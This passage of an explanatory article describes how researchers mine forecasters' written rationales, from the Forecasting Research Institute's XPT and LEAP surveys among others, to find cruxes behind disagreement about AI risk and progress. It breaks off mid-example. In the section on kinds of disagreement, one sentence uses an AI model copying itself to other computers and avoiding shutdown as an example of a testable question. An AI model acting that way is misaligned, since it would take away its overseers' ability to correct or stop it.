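# Mining written forecast rationales to find what drives disagreement about AI

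## Forecasts, written rationales and what counts as a crux

People who forecast how artificial intelligence will develop often write down their reasons as well as their numbers. Researchers study these rationales, by hand and increasingly with language models, to find out which beliefs lead forecasters to disagree. The work draws on forecasting research, the computational analysis of arguments, and double crux, a technique for productive disagreement. It usually concerns how fast AI will advance and how much harm it may do. Well-informed people give very different answers to these questions, and the outcome may be decades away.

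In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which people who disagree design tests of their disagreement. Participants estimated the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a final median of 20% among participants who were concerned about AI and 0.12% among the sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters (generalists with a record of very accurate forecasts in tournaments). Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so unfamiliarity with those arguments probably does not explain the gap. The remaining question is which belief, if somebody could settle it, would bring the two forecasts together.

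### Rationales and drivers

A forecast is a probability, or sometimes a date or quantity, that a person gives in answer to a precise question about the future. A rationale is the forecaster's free-text explanation of it. A driver is a reason or factor cited in the rationale for raising or lowering the forecast. One concerned participant in the FRI project cited regulation as a driver when they lowered their forecast from 21% to 18%, writing that some regulation that meaningfully reduces risk now seemed somewhat likely, at least in the EU and the US. Several sceptics cited the number of separate steps between today's systems and extinction, any of which might fail to happen.

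A driver belongs to one person's text, whereas a crux is a proposition whose resolution would, in expectation (averaged over the possible answers, each weighted by its probability), shrink the gap between at least two people's forecasts. A rationale rarely shows whether a driver is also a crux, because writers explain why their forecast is high or low but seldom say what they would forecast if that reason were false. A candidate crux is a proposition that text analysis suggests is a crux, before any numerical test.

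### From double crux to a measurable property

The term "crux" comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. In its double crux exercise, two people disagree about a statement A, for example that middle school students should wear uniforms. They look for a second statement, B, that they also disagree about. The person who accepts A must be willing to drop it if B is false, and the person who rejects A must be willing to accept it if B is true. CFAR's example of B is that uniforms soften class divisions, because pupils can no longer tell each other's family income from their clothes. Finding B counts as progress even before anyone has checked it, because both people now accept "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A", and so know what evidence to look for.

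The procedure starts with defining terms and picking a specific test case. Each person then searches for their own cruxes and compares them with the other's. Finally, both imagine B settled each way and ask whether they would really change their minds. This last check is useful because a person's stated reasons can hide their true crux. Duncan Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, describes how someone who wants to win an argument may bury the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points, so that the opponent wastes time on the other ten. A reader of a forecast rationale that lists eleven reasons has much the same problem, even if the forecaster isn't trying to win an argument.

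The original definition of a crux needs adjusting for probabilities, because it treats a belief as something a person either keeps or gives up, and a forecaster who moves from 20% to 12% does neither. Some conclusions also rest on many partial supports. CFAR gives the example of a person with eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough, so no single discovery is decisive for that person.

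FRI replaced the yes-or-no condition with a quantity. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of two imaginary forecasters, Alice and Bob, who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% and 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes "transformative" economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it does not. They disagree almost entirely about whether that growth will happen, which Alice thinks is 1% likely and Bob 44%, so the growth question is a double crux in numerical form. In 2030, they will either both put extinction at 90% or put it at roughly 0.1% and 0.7%, and their gap of 39 percentage points will nearly disappear.

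Two measures express how close a real question comes to that ideal. Value of information (VOI) measures how much one forecaster expects the answer to change their belief. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes software to compute both, and describes its purpose as "assessing the cruxiness of questions". Researchers want to score questions, and not only forecasts, because they can't wait until 2100 to learn which group was right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

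Usage still varies. Some people call any event that would dramatically change their mind a "crux", even if it is very unlikely. FRI calls those events red flags and keeps "crux" for questions that matter after weighting by probability. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models, uses the word for any subquestion whose answer would shift beliefs about a larger question, even if nobody disagrees. That definition is sensible for someone deciding what to find out next, but too broad for explaining why two people differ.

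### Mention, difference and influence

A reason is a crux only if the two sides differ on it and changing it would change a forecast. These are separate conditions, and a reason can meet both even if forecasters rarely mention it.

If every rationale in both camps cited the coming of very capable AI, a tally of reasons would put it at the top of both lists, but it would explain none of the gap between their forecasts. FRI asked its participants about "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance of its arrival by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. In a rough calculation with medians that assumes catastrophe requires powerful AI, replacing the sceptics' 90% with the concerned group's 88% lowers the sceptics' forecast of catastrophe from 0.12% to about 0.117%, slightly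 further from the concerned group's 20%. The camps must therefore disagree about what happens once such AI exists, or how soon.

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, apply the same rule to forecasts that language models write. When a model forecasts many times whether Frontier Airlines will file for bankruptcy, a belief about the airline's cash that appears in every run is not a crux, however important it sounds. The weight given to a rival airline's recent bankruptcy can be a crux if it varies between runs. Reber and colleagues therefore treat a crux as a property of a set of forecasts, which cannot be identified by reading only one of them. They also compare forecasts that reach the same conclusion, because such forecasts can still disagree about a premise.

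There is a short argument for why difference is necessary. Let *q* be the probability that both forecasters give to some event. The first would hold forecast *a*₁ if the event happens and *a*₀ if it does not, and the second would hold *b*₁ or *b*₀. For a coherent forecaster, today's number is the weighted average of the two possible later ones, so *a* = *q a*₁ + (1 − *q*) *a*₀, and likewise for *b*. The expected difference after the answer comes in is then

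*q*(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (1 − *q*)(*a*₀ − *b*₀) = *a* − *b*,

which is the difference they started with. The size of the gap, ignoring its sign, can on average only stay the same or grow.

For example, one of FRI's questions was whether the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, would be solved by 2030. The median forecast in both groups was 5%. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would be 2% if the problem were solved and about 24% if it were not, so the question matters a great deal to them. The sceptics' median would stay at 0.10% either way. A solution would nearly close the gap between the groups, but both think it equally unlikely, and the gap would widen slightly in the other 95% of cases, so the two effects cancel when the medians are weighted by probability.

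A question that divides two groups but has little influence on their forecasts is easy to mistake for a crux, because the groups visibly argue about it. The concerned group's median probability that governments would require testing of AI models before deployment was 80%, and the sceptics' was 10%, one of the widest gaps on any of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) questions. Yet the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 21% with or without the requirement, and the sceptics' was 0.10% in both cases. An analyst who saw only the rationales could easily have put this question near the top of a list of candidate cruxes. In its summary of the project, FRI says that commonly discussed topics such as AI's near-term economic effects did not look like strong cruxes either.

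Difference and influence together do not guarantee that two people will converge. The answer to a question can push them further apart, for instance when each reads the same event as support for their own view. FRI calls a question with that expected effect a divergent crux. If "crux" is used in the narrower sense of something that would shrink the gap, only a convergent crux qualifies.

### Five kinds of disagreement

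How to handle a crux depends on what type of claim it is. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) divides the premises of arguments about AI into forecasts, causal claims, definitions, evaluations and claims about current facts. Disagreements fall into the same five types.

Whether a present AI model can copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown is a question of current fact, which a test on that model can answer if both sides trust the test. Whether any model will be able to do this by 2030 is a forecast. No measurement made today can settle it, but evidence will accumulate and the date will eventually arrive. Whether the ability would make a catastrophe much more likely is a causal question, and here waiting may not help. People with a forecasting dispute assign different probabilities to a model gaining the ability, while people with a causal dispute assign different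 probabilities to a catastrophe if a model does gain it. People with a causal dispute can therefore agree that a model will gain the ability and still disagree about the consequences after it does. To make progress, they need research on the mechanism, ideally an experiment for which the rival accounts predict different results.

People can also disagree because they define terms differently, in which case both may be right about the world as each describes it. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA officer in the 1950s, whose analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. The probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%. Numerical forecasts remove that ambiguity, but the event itself still has to be defined. FRI had to specify how few survivors, and for how long, would count as an unrecoverable collapse (one of its criteria was fewer than a million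 people for at least a million years). More evidence about AI doesn't help settle a dispute over definitions. Stating the question in each person's sense and collecting forecasts for each version shows whether any disagreement is left. CFAR counts it as a success when a dispute dissolves this way.

Values should not affect a probability, since how bad extinction would be does not change how likely it is. They do affect how people respond to a forecast. One sceptic in the FRI project thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Two people with identical forecasts can also want opposite policies. Data will not settle that kind of disagreement, and Koçak, Puranam and Truong instead suggest negotiation and reframing a proposal in terms of what the other side cares about.

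*Decoding cultural conflicts* (Koçak, Puranam and Yegin, 2023) reports earlier experiments suggesting that people notice the distinction. Participants read short descriptions of disputes and rated clashes over values as harder to resolve than clashes over causes. The paper illustrates the difference with a company that is considering opening a daycare centre. Colleagues may disagree about whether it would relieve employees with children, which is a causal question, or about whether such relief is inclusive or unfair to everyone else, which is a question of values. The ratings show what observers expect, not how real disputes ended, but these expectations matter because someone who mistakes a causal dispute for a moral one may never look for the experiment that would narrow it.

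### From text to test

To find a crux, researchers first collect the rationales together with the forecasts they explain. They then put the rationales into a form they can compare. They may tag and count the drivers, extract the premises of each argument (including implicit premises, which the argument needs but its author did not state), or draw a causal map of what each writer says causes what. A point where the two sides differ is a candidate crux.

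Researchers usually have to reword a candidate crux before they can test it. Dai and colleagues give examples for the question of whether the United States will have a recession within two years. "Will the U.S. economy show signs of weakness?" is relevant but too vague to resolve, whereas people can check whether investment in AI data centres will plateau or contract in the next six months. Researchers then ask each forecaster how likely the checkable event is, and what probability they would give the main outcome if it happened, which is called a conditional forecast. The forecast if the event does not happen can be calculated from these answers and the forecaster's overall forecast. For example, someone who gives the main outcome a 20% chance overall and the event a 35% chance, and who would raise their forecast to 28% if the event occurred, must be at about 15.7% if it does not, because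 (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 ≈ 0.157. Comparing these numbers with those of a forecaster who disagrees shows whether learning the answer would bring the two closer together. If neither forecast moves, the candidate is not a crux, even if many rationales mentioned it.

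## How rationales are collected and what their wording predicts

Most of the large collections of rationales about AI come from tournaments and surveys by FRI. The tournaments and surveys differ in who took part, what participants earned and how FRI asked the questions, all of which affected what people wrote.

### Where the texts come from

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks from AI, nuclear weapons and other sources. They stopped updating their forecasts about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants went through four stages, working with teams to refine their own forecasts and rationales. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and the researcher Rose Hadshar, FRI wanted rationales that would persuade other people and make their forecasts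 more accurate, and it gave prizes for good ones.

FRI used "reciprocal scoring" to reward forecasts for years after 2030. Forecasters gave their own probability and predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted their peers most accurately scored highest. Participants therefore had a financial reason to learn what everyone else thought, whether or not they found it convincing.

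Each team also summarised its members' main arguments. These summaries are convenient to analyse, but counting how often an argument appears in them shows only how many teams reported it, and an analyst may not be able to match an argument to the probability given by the person who made it. The summaries also explain only overall forecasts, not conditional ones. FRI did ask how likely extinction would be if AI could fully replace human labour by 2070, but in a survey after the tournament that fewer people answered.

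The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI launched in June 2025, collects a plain-text rationale from each person for each question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. FRI also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each survey has five or six questions. Experts earn about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8, and FRI adds prizes for accuracy and for the best rationales.

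The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) planned to survey the panel monthly for at least three years. The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, according to FRI's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, so the actual interval has been closer to six weeks. By then the panel's experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact. Repeating questions lets researchers compare what the same person wrote before and after changing a forecast, and it also makes the date of each rationale important. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the fourth survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and that AI systems' benchmark results then outpaced most panellists' near-term forecasts.

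The first three LEAP surveys produced 1.7 million words of rationales, but almost two-thirds of them came from the public, so a tally of the whole collection would mostly describe non-experts. The expert sample is also skewed, because 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people concerned about AI risk, compared with 14% of those FRI invited. Murphy and colleagues reweight the forecasts to correct for this and find that it makes little difference. Counts of reasons in the text still need the same weights, or arguments favoured by effective altruists will look more common among experts than they are.

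The newest of the three collections comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents forecast American economic growth, labour-force participation, inequality and other outcomes for 2030 and 2050. They forecast first taking everything into account, and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses every freelance programmer and beats humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do but don't specify how widely people use it.

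Respondents also gave their own probability for each scenario, which allowed Karger and colleagues to separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its effects. Disagreement about effects was the larger part. Rationales for an overall growth forecast often don't separate the two. For example, someone who expects ordinary growth because "adoption will be slow" has not said how capable they think AI will become.

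### What incentives, teams and formats do to the text

People write more when their reasoning will be graded, but they do not necessarily forecast much better. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, by Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, analysed rationales from geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2010 onwards. In one year, the organisers told some forecasters that they would be judged on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines, not on accuracy. Among trained people working alone, this group averaged 62 words per rationale and the ordinary group 46. In teams, the averages were 73 and 54. Accuracy was similar between the groups in both settings. Across all four years, grading the reasoning added about 21 words per rationale and improved accuracy less than half as much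 as training did.

LEAP's prizes could have a similar effect. Human judges and language models score the rationales, and FRI keeps the criteria secret so that participants can't tailor their writing to them. But the secrecy also means that if many winning rationales discuss a counterargument, outside analysts can't tell whether the writers took it seriously or guessed that judges would like to see it.

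Teams also change the text because members read and borrow each other's reasons. In *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018) studied 982 participants in the same series of tournaments. The organisers had randomly assigned some to work alone and others to teams of 12 to 15. Only the researchers saw what the solo forecasters wrote, whereas team members could read each other's explanations. Some gave a teammate's judgement as their reason, including one who wrote that they were following a named colleague's lead at 55%. In ordinary teams, the most active member often posted at least eight times as many explanations as the average member. If an argument appears in ten rationales from the same team, it may have persuaded ten people, or the others may have copied it from one talkative member.

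Many forecasters write no rationale. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, started with 426,909 predictions from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site where explanations are optional. About 13% were left after they removed predictions with little or no text and people who rarely wrote any. LEAP avoids most of this loss by asking for a rationale every time, but the answers are short. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, or about eight minutes per question including the background reading, and the average expert rationale is 92 words long. A rationale of that length can cover a driver or two, but seldom the chain of premises that connects them to the forecast. Superforecasters take about twice as long, and 23% of their rationales exceed 200 words, compared with 8% of the experts'. A superforecaster may therefore mention more drivers than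 an expert simply because they wrote more.

The details of a question determine which reasons are relevant to it. The XPT defined extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000, so teams argued about whether an AI would bother to kill people in very remote places. That argument hardly matters for the separate question about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. An analyst who compared the two sets of rationales might conclude that forecasters think differently about extinction and catastrophe, when they were only responding to different definitions.

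Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP report, gives a clearer example in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Mayland answered 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 (about twice the panel's median) and 80% for 2040. His 2027 figure was low because of the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, not scepticism about AI. The institute recognises a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years, so a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027. Mayland suspected that other panellists had read the question differently, and warned that a poorly defined question can produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

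The format of the answer can matter even more than the definition. In an earlier FRI survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw the odds of some rare events for comparison. No reasons those respondents might have given would have explained a difference of that size.

### The LEAP question that FRI corrected

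One question in the first LEAP survey shows how misreading the forecasts can lead to misreading the rationales. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked panellists to forecast what percentage of the LEAP panel would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts forecast that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario.

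Murphy and colleagues at first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. Critics on an online forum pointed out that FRI had asked for a share of votes, not a probability. FRI agreed and changed its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

The two quantities can differ a good deal. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. They expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share of votes they should expect is

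0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 15% = 28%.

FRI scores these answers by squared error, so the panellist's best answer is 28%. Under absolute error, it would be 15%, the share the panellist expects in the more likely case. Someone with the same beliefs who took the question to be about their own view would answer 20%. Someone who instead thinks rapid progress is 28% likely, and trusts the whole panel to recognise it, would also answer 28%. The answers alone therefore don't show whether two people agree about AI.

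FRI had a sensible reason for asking in this way, since nobody can determine objectively which scenario came true, but FRI can count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward the people who predicted them. It also argued that the mistake had little effect on its main findings, because this was one question out of 18 and other evidence supported them. That is a fair defence of the report, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the rationales for this question, because nobody knows how many people misread it. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, later said that he had misread the question.

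Someone who took the question literally might have written that most experts will be reluctant to call any progress "rapid". An analyst who assumes that every rationale is about AI would record this claim about the panel as doubt about the technology. If people who read the question literally also gave systematically higher or lower answers, the analyst could mistake the two readings of the question for two views about AI and find a "crux" between them.

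The choice of scenarios caused a similar problem. The lowest option was "slow", so someone who expected almost no progress had to treat it as the nearest match. One of the LEAP researchers said some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived, while one critic put the chance of reaching it by 2030 at well under 0.1%. People with either view might expect a large vote for "slow", but for nearly opposite reasons.

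The rationales can at least help to detect the problem, because a written explanation sometimes shows that its author misread the question, which a number alone doesn't. Before tagging any drivers, an analyst could sort these rationales by the question each writer seems to have answered and set aside the unclear ones. It would be better to ask for each person's own probability first and ask about the panel's vote separately. The survey on economic effects did ask for respondents' own probabilities.

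### Whether wording predicts accuracy

Researchers have tested whether the wording of rationales is related to how well people forecast, using geopolitical and financial questions, which resolve soon enough to give clear results. A relationship would suggest that rationales are more than justifications added after the fact.

Zong and colleagues measured skill with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and adjusted it for how hard each question was. Their final dataset from Good Judgment Open contained 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people. They compared the 500 most accurate forecasters with the 500 least accurate. The most accurate wrote longer explanations, with 69 words and punctuation marks per explanation compared with 47 for the least accurate. They also used more numbers, quotations and expressions of uncertainty,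 referred more to the past, and used less emotional language.

The researchers then trained several models to tell good forecasters from bad ones by their text alone, a task on which guessing would be right half the time. BERT, an early language model, was right 74.5% of the time at telling the top 100 forecasters from the bottom 100. With the top and bottom 1,000, which include many people of middling skill, its accuracy fell to 65.1%. When BERT ranked people by only their first explanation, 67 of its top 100 turned out to be in the better half of forecasters. Ranking people by the accuracy of their first forecast put 62 of the top 100 in the better half, and it required waiting for the outcome.

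A second test used 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted company earnings. The models had to distinguish each analyst's more accurate forecasts from their less accurate ones, and BERT was right 64% to 71% of the time. Most of the cues pointed the same way as in the first test, but uncertain wording did not. Skilled forecasters on Good Judgment Open expressed more uncertainty than unskilled ones, while the analysts' accurate notes expressed less than their inaccurate notes. Zong and colleagues suggest that good forecasters hedge more in general, but that any given person is more likely to be right when they feel sure. Analysts who hedged more did tend to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.24), but 19 people are far too few to confirm this explanation. Hedging in a single rationale could therefore be associated with either higher or lower accuracy.

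Karvetski and colleagues looked more for habits of reasoning than for particular words. They trained a model to recognise comparison classes, meaning references to how often similar things have happened before, and used software to score dialectical complexity, meaning how far a text weighs opposing views against each other. Their first dataset had 27,507 rationales by 485 people from a 2019 tournament, and their second had 69,263 rationales from the tournaments of 2010 to 2015. Comparison classes correlated with accuracy at 0.18 in the first dataset and 0.32 in the second, and dialectical complexity at 0.20 and 0.28. Both predicted accuracy better than length did, which matters because longer rationales score higher on both measures. Adding more arguments for the same side was less useful.

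These effects are real but modest. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. Some of the correlation may come from training, since the organisers of the earlier tournaments taught many participants to use comparison classes, and the same training made them more accurate in other ways. The 2019 figure is probably a better guide to how well an untrained person's text predicts accuracy. Reading the rationales still predicted accuracy better than asking forecasters about their methods. In one year, forecasters ticked a box if they had used a comparison class. Their ticks correlated with accuracy at 0.15, while the use of comparison classes that the model detected in the same people's rationales correlated at 0.33.

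Horowitz and colleagues took a less directed approach, using a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each text as a mixture of those groups. Of the 45 topics it produced, one concerned teamwork, another sharing information, and a third reasoning about probabilities. In teams made up of the previous year's best forecasters, people whose explanations combined teamwork with either of the other two topics were more accurate, though the result for probabilistic reasoning was only weakly significant. Neither pattern appeared in ordinary teams. Because the researchers picked a few of the 45 topics to examine, these results are better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding about forecasters in general.

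AI systems now write rationales too. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the reasoning of three AI forecasting systems alongside forecasts from experts and an online community, and records how the questions resolve. Researchers could use such collections to check whether the old wording cues still predict accuracy. They may not, because a language model can add a base rate and a "however" to any forecast, good or bad, and so can people who write with its help.

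The cues also may not apply to forecasts about AI. The geopolitical questions usually closed within weeks or months, whereas many of the AI questions run to 2040 or 2100. FRI has scored 38 XPT questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. Those results offer little reason to give extra weight to rationales written in the style of a superforecaster.

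Finding a crux, the belief that separates two forecasters, requires reading the content of their rationales, because even a perfect measure of skill would show only how they reason. One question in the 2019 tournament was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster noted that the last known launch had been in 2017. Another noted that the country had carried out several tests in 2017 and might return to that tactic. Both used the historical record, as good forecasters tend to do, but the first fact suggests a low probability and the second a higher one. To find their crux, an analyst has to ask whether each forecaster thought the diplomacy since 2017 had really ended the testing.

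## Tagging and counting the reasons forecasters give

A collection such as LEAP's holds thousands of rationales, too many to compare by reading them side by side. Researchers instead use qualitative coding, a social science method in which they attach short labels, called codes or tags, to passages and then count the labels. In studies of forecasts, each tag usually stands for a driver.

### Building a codebook

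The analyst starts by reading a sample, perhaps 50 rationales out of several hundred, and writes down every reason that seems to affect a forecast. The list will contain many near-duplicates, such as "companies are slow to change" and "factories took decades to adopt electricity". The analyst decides which to merge and writes up the result as a codebook. A useful entry has a name, a definition, an example and rules for borderline cases. The entry for "slow adoption" might include any claim that organisations will take years to use AI that already exists, and exclude claims that AI itself will improve slowly. Without the exclusion, coders would confuse beliefs about AI progress with beliefs about AI's effects.

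Coders then mark the drivers in every text. They must decide whether to count people or mentions. A forecaster who mentions slow adoption four times adds one to a count of people and four to a count of mentions, so counting mentions gives extra weight to people who write at length. Finally, the analyst compares how often different groups, such as experts and the public or high and low forecasters, cite each driver. Coding mistakes can distort this comparison.

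Researchers call a codebook inductive if they build it from the texts and deductive if they fix it in advance. An inductive codebook can include reasons that nobody predicted. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, a few forecasters argued that AI might keep more people in work by lengthening lives so much that they could no longer afford to retire. An economist drawing up a list beforehand would probably have left that out. But the categories in an inductive codebook depend on the sample and the question. LEAP's analysis of forecasts about AI-discovered drugs has a category for the time regulators take to approve a drug, while its analysis of electricity use has one for more efficient chips. An analyst can't combine those lists to see which reasons recur across questions.

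A fixed codebook is better when researchers ask the same question more than once. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel how much AI would affect society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If coders tagged both sets of rationales with the same codebook, they could see which reasons became more common as the forecasts rose. If they used a new codebook for each survey, the reasons might seem to change only because the categories had. A common compromise is to develop the codebook on a sample of rationales, then freeze it before tagging the rest.

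### How Karger and colleagues tagged rationales with language models

Karger and colleagues had a language model read the rationales for four economic outcomes, including GDP growth and labour-force participation, and propose a list of drivers. People then analysed the rationales themselves, looked for inconsistencies and adjusted the list to cover all the reasons respondents had given. A second model tagged each occurrence of each driver, and the researchers compared how often each driver appeared across groups.

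For forecasts about policies, such as a universal basic income, they reversed the order. People first read some of the rationales, identified the likely drivers and checked whether respondents had misunderstood the question. Language models then confirmed and extended the list and made a rough count. The order matters because the first list influences what everyone looks for next. Someone checking a model's list will easily spot a driver that doesn't belong, but may overlook one that is missing. People who start by reading only some of the rationales can miss rare drivers, but they are more likely to notice that respondents misread the question before anyone counts the misreadings as reasons.

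Economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 an average probability of 61.4%, yet their median forecast for annual GDP growth over the five years to 2030 was 2.5%, up from 2.4% over the previous five years. In their rationales, they most often attributed this modest growth to slow and uneven adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. They also cited trade wars, an ageing population, falling immigration, climate change and limited supplies of energy and chips.

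Slow adoption was the leading reason for expecting modest growth, but not necessarily the leading reason overall. The list of themes that economists mentioned most in their growth rationales starts with AI raising productivity through automation, followed by historical growth trends, adoption lags, economic and political headwinds, extreme outcomes under rapid AI progress, and a shortage of workers. Karger and colleagues describe these frequencies only in words, so readers can't tell whether slow adoption appeared in 30% of the rationales or 80%.

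The professional groups gave broadly similar reasons. AI policy researchers mentioned a possible investment bubble more than any other group, and superforecasters were the only group whose leading driver was the historical growth trend. The median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% for economists, AI experts and superforecasters, and 2.4% for the public, so there is almost no gap between the medians for these differences to explain.

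Comparing high and low forecasters is more informative. Those with low growth forecasts were more likely to mention economic and political headwinds. Those with high forecasts referred more to extreme risks under rapid AI progress, including war and human extinction. One superforecaster expected growth of 3.84% a year by 2030, which was among the higher forecasts, and also saw a 40% chance of extinction if anyone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Someone who expects very powerful AI has grounds to expect both faster growth and greater danger, so mentioning the danger is probably a sign of that belief rather than a cause of the high growth forecast.

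Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Economists expected it to fall from 62.6% in January 2025 to 61% in 2030. The most common themes in their rationales were AI replacing workers, workers moving into other occupations, demographic change and the historical rate. Many forecasters expected job losses in the short term but thought new kinds of work would make up for them later. They thought demographic change could push participation either way, because an ageing population lowers it but more older people and women might take jobs.

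Economists emphasized more than other groups that people would give up looking for work after their skills became obsolete. Other forecasters imagined a society so rich that many people would choose not to work. Either outcome would lower the labor force participation rate, so two people could both forecast 55% even if one expected mass hardship and the other expected mass leisure.

### Reasons for expecting fast or slow progress

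FRI analyzes LEAP one driver at a time, comparing what high and low forecasters wrote about each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers a survey from August and September 2025, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts answered 30% or less, and another quarter answered 81% or more.

High forecasters often cited AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the seven prize problems. Low forecasters replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, and that mathematicians had solved only one of the prize problems in 25 years. Most high forecasters thought improved versions of existing language models would be enough,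 particularly with specialised tools and human help. Low forecasters often thought success would require a different kind of AI.

The best candidate crux among these is whether existing kinds of model are enough, because the two sides directly disagree about it. Both accept the Olympiad medals but disagree about what they imply for research mathematics. Some of the gap may also come from definitions, since high forecasters tended to read "substantially assist" more broadly than low forecasters did.

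Experts also drew opposite conclusions about the general pace of AI from the same recent history. Murphy and colleagues quote one who thought that progress since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another called the previous three years "qualitatively immense" and thought the next five could lead to highly autonomous systems. Coders would tag both rationales "recent progress". Experts who doubted the short timelines of AI company leaders cited failed predictions, including Elon Musk's about self-driving cars, or argued that major systems take longer than four or five years to change.

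The summaries that XPT teams wrote preserve more of an argument than a tag does. But FRI and Hadshar condensed those summaries again in their account of the tournament's AI timelines, and each round of summarising leaves something out. Readers can't tell whether a missing argument was rare or the summariser thought it unimportant.

In LEAP's eighth survey, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists directly what would enable or block AGI by 2040. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the expert panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and gave a 25% chance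 that it would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two median probabilities gives a rough probability of 20% for AGI by 2039.

A typical expert therefore thinks AGI is unlikely by 2040 but likely this century, so an obstacle they name is probably a reason for delay. Coders who tagged it as doubt that AGI is possible would misrepresent the expert, so the codebook needs to record the date as well as the driver. Asking directly about obstacles prompts people to mention things they would otherwise have left out, but they may list obstacles that had no effect on their forecast.

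Rationales can also reveal disagreements between people whose forecasts are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a survey in which the median expert expected the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million. Some forecasters attributed high valuations to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to increase revenue without the companies hiring more people. A fall in share prices would fit the bubble explanation and count against the one about agents, even if both groups had given the same number.

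### Why the most common reason may explain nothing

Suppose an analyst tags the rationales of 100 people with high forecasts and 100 with low forecasts, and finds the following:

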